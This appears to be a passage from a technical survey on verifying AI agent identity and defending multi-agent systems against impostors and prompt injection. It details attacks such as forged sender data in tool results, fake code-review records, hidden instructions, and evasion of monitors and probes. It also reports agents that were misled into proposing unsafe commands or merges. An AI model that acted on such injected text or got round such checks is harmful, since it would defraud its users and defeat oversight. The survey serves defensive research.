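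Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) do not require a shared login service. An agent's owner creates an identifier linked to a key pair and publishes the public key in a registry, often a blockchain. Anyone can then check that an agent holds the matching private key. This shows that the agent is using the same key as before, but not that the agent belongs to the supplier. To show that, the agent presents a verifiable credential, a signed statement from an issuer such as an auditor or the supplier itself. The recipient still has to decide which issuers to trust.

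A company could use SPIFFE for the orchestrator, OpenID Connect for the finance director, and a DID with credentials for a supplier's agent.

### What decentralised login costs

In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and timed such a system. Each agent has two key pairs, one for everyday signatures and one for changing its published record. To log in, the agent signs its credentials together with a one-time number from the agent checking it. The checking agent looks up the public key on the blockchain and verifies the signature and the number. It also confirms that it trusts the issuers and that the credentials belong to this agent and have not expired.

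Registering an agent took 15.37 seconds on a test network, and the researchers estimated that it would cost $0.88 at average prices on the real network. That is cheap for a payments agent that runs for a year, but a company that registered 1,000 temporary agents a day would pay $880 a day. Each login took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. By comparison, checking the signatures took very little time.

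AgentDID also tests whether an agent is working properly and has the same record of the conversation as its partner. With these checks, the whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds. The time barely changed as the number of agent pairs logging in at once rose from one to 50, and with 50 pairs the system completed 3.25 procedures a second. This is encouraging, but the paper is concerned with millions of agents, and a test with 50 pairs does not show where the system would slow down.

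The experiments measured speed and cost, not resistance to attack. The researchers rely on a proof for security, but its argument about the shared record has a gap. To confirm the record, an agent signs a digest of the conversation. According to the proof, an agent could give a false answer only by forging a signature or finding two conversations with the same digest. But a malicious agent can keep an accurate copy of the conversation, sign the correct digest with its own key, and still act on other instructions. The check can detect an honest agent that has lost part of a conversation, but it is weak evidence about a dishonest one.

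### A formal definition of impersonation

*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, an October 2026 paper by Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), defines impersonation mathematically. Let X be the party making a request, v the identifier it presents and σ its signature. Then

Impersonates(X, v, σ) := checkProof((DID, v), σ) = true ∧ idValToEnt(v) ≠ X

In this sense, X impersonates someone when X's signature passes the cryptographic check for an identifier v that belongs to someone else. This definition doesn't cover the case where the researcher deceived Ash with a display name, because that attack involved no signature.

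Ramil and colleagues prove that an attacker without an agent's private key has only a negligible chance of passing as that agent, assuming that signatures are unforgeable and that the registry returns the right owner. The attacker must present either the real agent's identifier, which requires forging the agent's signature, or a different identifier, which won't pass as the real agent's because each identifier belongs to exactly one party.

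The theorem also assumes that the attacker has not stolen the key. An attack with a stolen key meets both conditions of the definition, so it counts as impersonation, but the theorem does not apply to it. The recipient can confirm the first condition and look up who owns v, but cannot tell who is using the key.

### Tests of the LDP protocol

*LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a protocol for communication between agents that includes more identity information than A2A. An LDP identity card has more than 20 fields, including the agent's principal, its public key and a fingerprint of its model. Agents sign each message with a one-time number and check that their trust domains are compatible before starting a conversation.

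In 100 simulated attacks, LDP detected 96% and A2A with bearer tokens detected 6%, with no false alarms for either. The attacks included replayed messages and agents that claimed abilities they lacked. The simulation applied fixed rules based on the fields and checks in each specification, so a protocol without a replay check was bound to miss replays. The figures therefore do not measure how well either protocol would resist a real attacker, and Prakash cautions against treating them as security benchmarks.

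Another experiment tested what happens when identity information is wrong. A model combined the opinions of three agents on 15 tasks, and another model scored the results out of 10. The average score was 7.85 without information about the agents' confidence, 7.65 with accurate information, and 6.85 when Prakash inflated one agent's confidence to 0.99 and marked it as verified.

Prakash concludes that an unverified confidence score can be worse than no score, and that this supports LDP's separate fields for recording verification. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were few tasks and the scores varied widely. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the one-point drop from the condition without information is only about 1.2 times its standard error. The experiment is also a reason not to rely on the verification field, since the false confidence score was falsely marked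 as verified. Such a mark is useful only if the recipient can check who made it and trusts that party's judgement. As with the attested labels that raised harm in TrustFork, a credible-looking statement can mislead an orchestrator more than having no statement would.

### The state of the standards

No finished standard covers everything an agent needs to prove its identity and authority. Otsuka and colleagues compared the main candidates in April 2026 and rated SPIFFE and the related WIMSE standards as ready for use, but only for identity. They found that A2A can protect the integrity of agent cards with signatures but leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols, and that there are gaps in the rules on how long tokens last and what they allow. They judged that MCP excludes identity by design.

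The IETF is working on a more complete way to identify agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying agents with existing standards such as OAuth and WIMSE instead of new ones. Its authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the March version rejected static API keys as a way to identify agents and gave each agent exactly one identifier.

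The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the proposal. The official record for Kasselman and colleagues' draft, last updated on 9 September 2026, shows that a working group draft has replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, not that the IETF has approved it as a standard.

A separate effort to standardise how agents talk to each other is less settled. In non-binding votes at a July 2026 meeting, participants favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51 but opposed its proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. Forkast reported before the meeting that the plans included possible work on A2A, if the open-source community agreed. According to the IETF slides for the meeting, the existing workload group would handle agent identity even if the new group goes ahead, so companies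 would still have to combine the results of several efforts.

In the United States, NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ideas for a possible project in February. Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. As of November, the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI means "Super Intelligence") still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come. A company that wants to secure its payments agent currently has to assemble existing parts itself.

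### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

An impostor with the orchestrator's private key can sign new orders, and every signature will be valid. NIST warns that developers often leave keys and tokens unprotected in settings files and logs, where an agent or an intruder can find them. Short-lived credentials reduce the damage. AgentDID's separate administrative key does too, because the owner can use it to replace a stolen everyday key and keep the agent's identifier. But until someone notices the theft, no one else can tell the impostor from the agent.

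An attacker may not need the key, because an orchestrator that acts on a false notice in an invoice will itself obtain a token and sign an order containing the false account number. That order will pass every check in the table above.

Bu (2026), in a message to the IETF's workload identity mailing list, suggests separating the component that uses credentials from the model that plans the work. Even if an attacker deceives the model, the credential component can still apply its own narrower rules. The separation helps only if that component can refuse the model's requests rather than sign whatever it receives.

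### When an agent changes

If a company gives its payments agent a new model but keeps the old key, a signature check will still identify it as the same agent. However, the agent may now respond differently to a false order. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the identity of the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the authority it has received. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

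Whether an updated agent counts as the same agent depends on the purpose of the check. A company needs an identifier that lasts through software updates to find out who is responsible for a payment, but it needs to know the agent's current model and instructions to predict whether the agent will resist an impostor. An AgentDID credential can include a score from a capability test. If the owner then replaces the model, the credential may remain valid for months even though the score describes the old model.

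Ramil and colleagues propose recording a digest of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This digest cannot serve as the agent's identifier, because every agent built from the same release has the same one. It also can't expose a later swap directly, because outsiders do not get to see the weights that are running. They therefore compare the agent's behaviour with its earlier record, and suspect a swap if at least one measure a moves further from its baseline than a set tolerance τₐ:

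|observed(a) − baseline(a)| > τₐ

For example, they would flag an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds but takes 220. A busy server could cause the same delay. The researchers acknowledge that a substitute model escapes detection if it stays within every tolerance. A substitute that behaves normally until it receives an order about a particular supplier could go undetected for months.

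When someone changes an agent's model or standing instructions, a company can require new tests and a new credential, and keep the old identifier so that responsibility remains clear. It can't do the same for every message the agent reads, even though a single message may change what the agent does next.

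## Using verified identity to limit what an agent does

An order that passes every identity check may still come from an orchestrator that acted on a false notice in an invoice. If the payments agent's model alone decides what happens next, the verified name is just another input to that decision. Designers can rely less on the model's judgement in four main ways, by marking the source of each passage more clearly, checking permissions in ordinary code, preventing outside text from determining which actions the agent takes, and asking the real principal to confirm.

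### Making the source plain to the model

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy. They trained it to answer as if any instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranking one were missing from its input.

This training seems to work well against simple attacks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's 935 standard injected instructions against an agent built on GPT-5.2 with no added defences, and only 0.2% succeeded. Edelman and colleagues' forged user messages worked far more often on the newer GPT-5.4, so the low figure does not extend to role spoofing.

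One possible reason is that models don't learn what the training is meant to teach. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model to tell system text from user text or only to recognise familiar attacks, and found that models often relied on shortcuts. The paper suggests leaving gaps in the position numbers that a model receives with its tokens, so that it can detect where one message ends and the next begins.

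Other researchers propose building the source into the model's input. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Role embeddings change these numbers for every token according to the harness's label for the source, so each word of an invoice carries the tool role, not just the tag at the start. Another design puts each role's text in a separate stream. The developers report better resistance to prompt injection, but Edelman and colleagues point out that none of them tested imitation role markers. Such markers should have less influence on a model that receives the true role with every token, but nobody has shown this.

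A theoretical result also favors changes in design over more training. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible when a model represents instructions and data in the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof does not estimate how often attacks will succeed.

Even a perfect separation of roles would not stop an impostor who writes in the user's channel, or an attacker who fakes a source inside a single tool result. Choi and colleagues studied the second attack. An email tool returns each message with a sender's address, supplied by the mail service, and a body, written by whoever sent it. The researchers wrote a body that the model read as containing a second email from someone else. The harness had correctly marked all of the text as a tool result, and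 the text contained no command to the agent. The agent carried on with the user's task, treating the false sender as real.

Attacks of this type succeeded 49.1% of the time against the same GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all the injected instructions. They also worked on real products. In one demonstration, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mistook a stranger's comment on a software project for one from the project's maintainer and proposed to run the commands in it.

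Choi and colleagues added six random characters, which an attacker could not predict, to the name of each data field and told the model to trust only fields with those characters. When the model only had to answer questions about structured data, this cut the attack success rate from 31–43% to at most 3% across six models. In full agent tasks, the rate fell only to 28.7%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed dropped slightly, from 86.5% to 83.3%. The attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction among those it was adding up.

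### Checking permissions in code

The tool that holds the payroll file can control access to it without relying on the model. When the records agent requests the file, the tool's code takes the requester's identity from a verified token, looks up what that person may see, and releases or withholds the file. Claiming to be the finance director in the conversation has no effect. By contrast, TrustFork's harness left the check before each action to the subagent that was about to act.

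Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give a precise account of what such checks should prevent. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions needed to carry out a user's request q. An agent exceeds its privileges if it takes an action τ outside that set:

τ ∉ T_q

An action here can be a tool call or a message to another agent, including the message's contents. If the director asks for an invoice total, sending the payroll file is outside T_q even though the director is allowed to see that file. Nobody can list T_q in advance for every request, so a company has to approximate it with rules.

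SEAgent labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes and records how information moves between them. Before each action, it checks the path so far against its rules, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. Because the record spans several agents, a rule can prevent a confused deputy attack in which an agent without payment rights gets a more privileged agent to pay on its behalf.

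In tests that included injected tool results, untrusted agents and confused deputies, no attack succeeded against SEAgent, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent, another system that enforces rules on tool calls, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. Task completion without an attack fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

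Results this good depend on how closely the rules fit the attacks. When Choi and colleagues tested Progent against their false data, 22.2% of attacks still succeeded. Progent blocked an attack when a rule constrained the detail the attacker had falsified. A rule that limits payments to accounts already on file would therefore stop the fraud, but simply allowing the payments agent to pay invoices would not.

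Rules can also permit more than their writers realise. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at IBM of an assistant that fixes software bugs. Its developers let it run only commands from an approved list, but two of the approved programs could launch other programs, so the testers could run whatever they wanted. The company in the running example could make a similar mistake by giving the orchestrator a single permission to "update supplier records". An agent that needs to correct a postal address could then also change a bank account.

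A permission check accepts any request that the rules allow from the identity presented. It therefore cannot detect a stolen login, or a genuine orchestrator acting on a false notice to request something the director is allowed to order.

### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a system from 2025, tries to stop that false notice from changing what the orchestrator does. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted material. Suppose the director asks an agent protected by CaMeL to pay the supplier's latest invoice:

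1. The planning model reads the director's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program: fetch the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the invoice.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the two values.
4. The software records that both values came from the invoice.
5. Before it makes the payment, the software checks the values and their origins against the company's policy.

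A command in the invoice cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads the invoice. But the invoice still supplies the account number, so without a policy in step 5, the program would pay $48,000 into whatever account the invoice gave. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the company's own supplier records would block the payment.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) separates these two kinds of protection. AgentDojo's banking tests combine 16 tasks with nine attacks, making 144 pairs. In 97 of these, the attacker needs an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so planning before reading is usually enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, the program already contains the kind of action the attacker wants, so the policy has to stop it.

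Enforcing the policy can be expensive. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cites a result in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Two later tests found a much higher cost:

| Test | Version | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | No policy | 66.7% | 1 of 240 runs |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | With policy | 37.5% | None of 231 runs |
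| Choi and colleagues, false data, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Choi and colleagues, false data, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, no policy | not given | 25.0% |
| Choi and colleagues, false data, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, strict policy | 36.5% | 0% |

The tests use different tasks and policies, and the banking figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 tasks. Still, both suggest that a company that turns on strict checks may lose roughly half of what its agent could do. Many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on something it has read, and strict rules block this along with the attacks.

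CaMeL also depends on the software tracking every value's origin. In its normal mode, with a policy but less thorough tracking, 23.1% of the false-data attacks succeeded. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped the label when the reading model extracted a value. Garby and colleagues found that the software marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but an attacker can also learn something when the variable stays the same.

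Randori is an agent built in a programming language whose tracking has been shown to be sound with computer-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without a policy, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs under attack. It stays useful partly because a program can explicitly endorse an outside value, which means accepting it as trustworthy for a stated purpose.

Both successful attacks exploited the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and pay as the file directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers had already excluded this case from what their system protects against. The invoice fraud closely resembles this case. A director who asks the agent to follow the payment details on an invoice has authorised payment to whatever account it shows. The software can trace the account number to the invoice, but cannot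 check whether the account belongs to the supplier.

In 2025, Jha and colleagues proposed ControlValve for multi-agent systems. While CaMeL plans one agent's tool calls, ControlValve first draws up a graph of which agents may call which others, with rules for each call, and then stops any run that departs from it. If the graph for summarising an invoice has no step that leads to the payments agent, a false error message cannot add one. When the task is to pay the invoice, however, permitted calls can still carry a false account number to the payments agent.

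None of these designs protects against an impostor whom the harness accepts as the user. The planning model treats the user's request as trustworthy, so an outsider who gets into the finance director's channel can control the plan.

### Losing the source between agents

Protecting each agent in a team separately does not protect the team. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL without a policy. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database did not affect the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the entire request as coming from its user,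 so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for outside data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. In their own tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Connecting the agents' protection therefore lowered the average rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The stronger reason to connect it is that an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the extra channel, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

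A message can also lose its source without an attack. For example, a requester says that an action has approval, one agent notes that it has not verified this, and another agent drops the warning when shortening the note. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured the effect of losing that warning. Eleven models acted as safety monitors and decided whether to approve each of 40 actions that would be proper only with verified approval, such as paying an invoice that lacked a purchase order.

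When the claim of approval was marked as unverified, Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the actions, Qwen2.5-14B approved 9%, and GPT-4o-mini approved 48%. When Hu removed both the marking and the name of the agent making the claim, the rates rose to 60%, 98%, and almost 100%, respectively. Some of the other monitors approved nearly everything even with the marking in place.

Ordinary summaries lost the warning completely in 10–13% of cases, and notes compressed for storage in memory lost it completely in 36–90%, depending on the model. When Hu passed the notes through both steps, three monitors approved 57–81% of the risky actions, compared with 0–5% when they read the original marking.

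Lost wording was only part of the cause. A better summariser preserved some wording about verification in 98% of its outputs, but two monitors still approved 43–48% of the risky actions. Its summaries tended to state the approval as a fact and mention the missing verification at the end. The original marking was an imperfect safeguard because it also led the monitors to refuse 47–100% of the safe requests.

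Most of the monitors were small open-weight models, so the rates may not apply to current commercial agents. But the results support the concern that an unverified claim can come to look like a fact without an attacker's help. In the running example, "someone claiming to be the finance director approved the new account, not verified" could reach the payments agent as "the finance director approved the new account".

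Telling the monitors to reject unverified approvals fixed the problem on some models, but led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu therefore recommends storing the verification status in a separate field that is tied to the claim and that software passes along unchanged. Hu did not test this. The field would be most reliable if the payments tool's code read it directly, so that no model had to interpret it.

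### Confirming with the real principal

Before an agent takes an action with serious consequences, the company can ask the real principal to confirm it over a channel the impostor does not control. For example, a payments tool can hold a request to change a supplier's bank account and send the finance director a message through an app on a phone the company has already registered. The message shows the supplier, the old account and the new one. If the director approves, the tool makes only that change. An outsider who has only imitated the director's emails does not receive the message and so cannot approve the change.

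The text the director reads before approving an action matters as much as the channel it arrives through. When the three coding agents in Choi and colleagues' demonstration asked the user for permission to run a command, they explained that the maintainer had recommended it. The researchers expect that many users would approve. In another demonstration, a contributor planted a false record of a code review. The agent then asked for permission to merge code it had never read, with an explanation that made the merge look safe. The tool's own code should therefore write the approval message, which should show the action the tool is about to take and leave out the agent's reasons for it.

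People can also miss text that an agent reads. Eykholt and colleagues tested a bug-fixing assistant that started work when a developer tagged a report. They hid instructions in text that the website did not display but the assistant received. The assistant's own team had assumed that anyone who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". A director who asks an agent to process an invoice has not agreed to every action the invoice might lead the agent to take, so the company should ask the director again before the agent changes the account.

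Each request costs time, and people who receive too many may stop reading them. Let p be the share of requests that are false, d the share of false requests the approver would catch, L the loss from a false one and k the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile on average if

p × d × L > k

If each confirmation costs the company $5 of the director's time and the director catches every false request, confirming the $48,000 payment is worthwhile when more than one in 9,600 such requests is false. Confirming a $50 refund is worthwhile only when more than one in ten is false. A director who approves dozens of requests a day may catch only half of the false ones, which would double both thresholds. Asking about small refunds could therefore make the director less likely to catch a false request for a large payment, although neither group of researchers measured how approvers' attention changes.

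### The payroll file and the bank account

The table compares an outsider posing as the finance director with a genuine orchestrator that has valid credentials but is acting on an attacker's text.

| Measure | Outsider posing as the director | Hijacked orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer marking of sources | Helps if the harness marks the message as external | Does not help, because the order really comes from the orchestrator |
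| Permission checks in code | Stop both requests if the outsider has no valid login | Stop only what the director's agents may not do |
| Keeping outside text from choosing actions | Stops planted commands, but not someone the harness accepts as the director | Prevents many hijackings, and can reject an account number from the wrong source |
| Confirmation by the director | Stops both requests if the director reads the message | Stops both if the tool sends the message and the director reads it |

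A permission check is enough to stop the outsider from getting the payroll file. To stop the hijacked orchestrator as well, the company could let agents acting for the director look up individual figures, and release the whole file only when the director personally logs in to the records system. This is less convenient for the director, but the orchestrator never has the file and so can't leak it. If the company relies on confirmation instead, the director has to respond before the file is sent, because nobody can recall it afterwards.

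The bank account is harder to protect because the director may be mistaken too. Someone posing as the supplier can send a convincing invoice with a new account number, and the director may approve it in good faith. Every check on the director's identity would pass, but only the supplier can confirm that the account is genuine.

The company could therefore let agents propose changes to bank details but not make them. The payments tool would keep paying the old account until an employee had confirmed the change with the supplier by telephone. Suppliers seldom change banks, so this would take only a few calls a year. The employee has to call a number that the company had on file before the request arrived, because an impostor who can put a false account on an invoice can also put a false telephone number on it.

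## Detecting an impostor from text and behaviour

A company cannot phone someone to verify every message its agents receive, and a credential check does not catch an impostor who has stolen the credential. Several research groups have therefore looked for signs of an impostor in the message or the sender's behaviour. Some detectors examine the internal state of the model that receives the message. Others compare the sender with a record of the genuine sender, and still others assess the message's content or question the sender.

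### Checking the model's attribution against the harness

The harness has a record of where each passage came from, so it can raise an alarm when the model attributes part of a tool result to the user. This requires a way to determine which source the model attributes a passage to.

Edelman and colleagues first tried to detect forgeries by having the user quote a passage and ask the model who had sent it. With the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, this caught every forgery in 1,000 conversations and raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean ones. When the researchers added a sentence to the forged text telling the model how to answer such questions, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

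They then used role probes, which use the model's hidden states to identify which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on whole generated conversations, with the roles in random order and every message filled with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, whereas Ye and colleagues had used single passages of web text. Because the generated text is gibberish, its style and meaning give no clue to the role, and the probe has to learn how the model internally represents the real role markers. When a forgery later misleads the model, a similar representation appears inside a tool result, where it does not belong.

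The probe scores each token, and the detector uses the highest token score as the score for the whole tool result. An attacker therefore cannot lower the score by padding a forgery with harmless text.

The researchers tested the detector on 2,156 clean samples and several thousand forgeries, counting only forgeries that had misled the model at least once in eight runs. On both models, the detector could catch more than 99% of these forgeries with no false alarms. It did better than classifiers trained on real examples of injected text, although its own training contained none. It also caught every forgery containing the added sentence that had defeated direct questioning.

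This is the best result for any detector discussed here, but zero false alarms in 2,156 samples is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. The researchers report no attack designed to deceive the probe. A company that rents a model cannot normally read its hidden states, so it would depend on the provider to run such a detector. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic has described using linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

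The detector also covers only role spoofing. If an outsider poses as the finance director in a channel that the harness tags as the user's, the harness and the model both attribute the message to the user, so the detector finds no disagreement. For the same reason, it misses a forged email inside a genuine tool result, like those Choi and colleagues wrote, if the model correctly attributes all of the text to the tool.

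### What different internal signals measure

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) reports much lower figures for a role probe. It compares five ways of detecting prompt injection from a model's internal state, using two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The tests used 2,000 attacks for each model and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. The attacks included many kinds of injection, not only those that imitate another role.

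They scored each method by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation:

AUROC = P(a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input)

AUROC measures how well a method ranks attacks above harmless inputs. A method that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every attack above every harmless input has an AUROC of 1. AUROC does not give the number of false alarms at any particular threshold.

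Gupta and Tembey calculated it separately for attacks the model obeyed and attacks it did not, using the same harmless inputs each time.

| Method and what it reads | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker: attention shifting from the task to outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe: signs that an agent has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
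| Role probe: outside text registering as a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens: attack-related words the model is close to producing | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield: differences between clean and injected inputs | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

"Attention" in the first row means the weight that a model gives to each earlier token. The role probe on Qwen scored an attack higher than a harmless input 82% of the time when the model obeyed the attack, and 63% of the time when it did not. Neither figure directly compares the attacks that the model obeyed with those it did not.

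These results are compatible with those of Edelman and colleagues, because the two probes measured different things. Gupta and Tembey placed the outside text in a user message and measured how much it resembled a system message. They call this an exploratory adaptation. Edelman and colleagues looked for text inside a tool result that the model did not treat as tool output.

The more useful finding is that the methods in the top three rows did best on attacks that succeeded, while the bottom two, PIShield and J-Lens, did best on attacks that failed. PIShield and J-Lens look for signs that an attack is present, and Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to reject. The other three did best on successful attacks perhaps because they measure something closer to the attack's influence on the reply.

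A company that chose a detector by its overall score could therefore choose badly. On Gemma, PIShield had the best overall AUROC, 0.935, compared with 0.707 for Attention Tracker, but Attention Tracker was better at picking out the attacks that worked. The evidence comes from two fairly small models and one prompt format, and the researchers strengthened some of the attacks to make them succeed. They also acknowledge that differences in wording or length between successful and failed attacks may account for some of the split.

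### Comparing a message with a person's writing

If the payments agent has years of the finance director's emails, software could compare a new message with them. Forensic linguists call this task authorship verification, and they have long dealt with deliberate imitation. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but linguists could still tell their writing apart because she used semicolons in different grammatical positions.

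Zeng and Nini tested how well GPT-4o can imitate a person's writing. They gave it samples of the person's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text in that style. The texts were work emails from the energy company Enron, text messages and tweets. They tried four kinds of prompt, ranging from a single sentence to detailed instructions, then used six verification methods to compare the results with the person's real writing.

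Each method produced a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed similarity if one person wrote both texts, divided by its probability if different people did. The imitations generally failed to pass as the target's work, and some methods rejected them more accurately than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to the model's more varied vocabulary, which made its text less predictable than the target's.

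The result is encouraging, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the attackers only wrote prompts. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, could imitate 100 Amazon product reviewers. Software represented each text's style as a list of numbers and measured the distance between these lists. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.265 of the target's writing.

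Most of the models struggled to imitate people's writing. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than people reuse their own. A separate check for copied text could catch that. Across the models, a person was easier to imitate when their own samples closely resembled one another. A finance director's very regular habits may therefore be easy for both the detection software and an impostor to learn.

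More determined attackers have done better. Alperin and colleagues (2025), cited by Gupta and Ishihara, used open models to deceive verification systems in up to 78% of attempts. These studies suggest that verification can stop a casual imitator but may not stop a skilled one.

Verification also makes mistakes when nobody is imitating anyone. In Gupta and Ishihara's tests on human reviews, the best style software had an AUROC of 0.961, so two reviews by different people looked more alike than two by the same person about 4% of the time. Each review was about 700 words long, whereas an order to change a bank account may be only two sentences. The director may also have a language model draft the order, and verification that relies partly on detecting a model's vocabulary would probably reject that genuine message too.

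### Fingerprints of models and agents

When the sender is an agent, its behaviour can reveal which model it runs on. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) recorded what browser agents did on web pages and trained a classifier to name the model behind each one. The classifier reached an F1 score of up to 96% across 14 models. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traps that lead attacking agents to write free text, because prose gives strong clues to the model version. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) identified agents from patterns in their network traffic alone. The method scored about 0.81 out of 1 when the test included unfamiliar agents, and it tended to confuse general-purpose agents that produce plain text.

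A fingerprint of this kind can help expose a false claim about a model, such as a subagent's description that names a frontier model when the subagent runs on a cheaper one. It is much weaker evidence that a message came from the company's own orchestrator, because an impostor can rent the same model and run it in the same harness. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which fingerprints the models behind coding agents, cautions that similar behaviour neither proves that two models have the same weights nor authenticates the connection to a remote service.

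Genuine agents also deviate from their own profiles. Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as a signal of identity partly because the same agent can respond differently to identical input. Models usually choose each token with some randomness, and an agent's context changes as it works. *Say Shibboleth* adds that the task can strongly affect behaviour. An orchestrator that normally summarises invoices may look like a different agent when someone asks it to plan a conference.

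Updates cause larger shifts, and the company may not know about them. *AgentProv* (2026), which proposes ways to audit the providers of agent models, cites a 2025 test in which Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models as having silently drifted from the reference version. An agent that relied on one of those 11 services could stop matching its profile without anyone at the company changing anything.

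Random variation also adds up across a profile. Suppose a company tracks 20 aspects of an agent's behaviour and raises an alarm if any one of them is outside its normal range, as Ramil and colleagues' rule would. If each aspect strays by chance 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm at each check is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The company could widen the ranges, but less accurate imitations would then pass. It could instead let the profile adjust to the agent's recent behaviour, which would handle gradual updates. But an impostor who had stolen the agent's key could change the profile little by little before giving a harmful order.

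### Judging the quality of a message

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes A-Trust, a method that judges each message between agents before it reaches the recipient. It checks six qualities: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality. To build it, the researchers collected more than 20,000 messages, most of which failed on exactly one of these qualities. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that different faults produced different patterns of attention, and they trained a simple classifier to recognise each fault from these patterns. If the score for any fault is too high, the system withholds the message. For doubtful facts, it first consults another model with access to web search.

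In tests against four attacks, including the agent-in-the-middle attack described earlier, A-Trust flagged 77–90% of malicious messages. It also flagged 7–10% of messages in runs without an attack. The tests covered four sets of tasks and three arrangements of agents. GPT-4o caught only 50–68% of malicious messages when asked to rate the same six qualities. A-Trust cut the success rate of the agent-in-the-middle attack from 74–95% to 14–25%.

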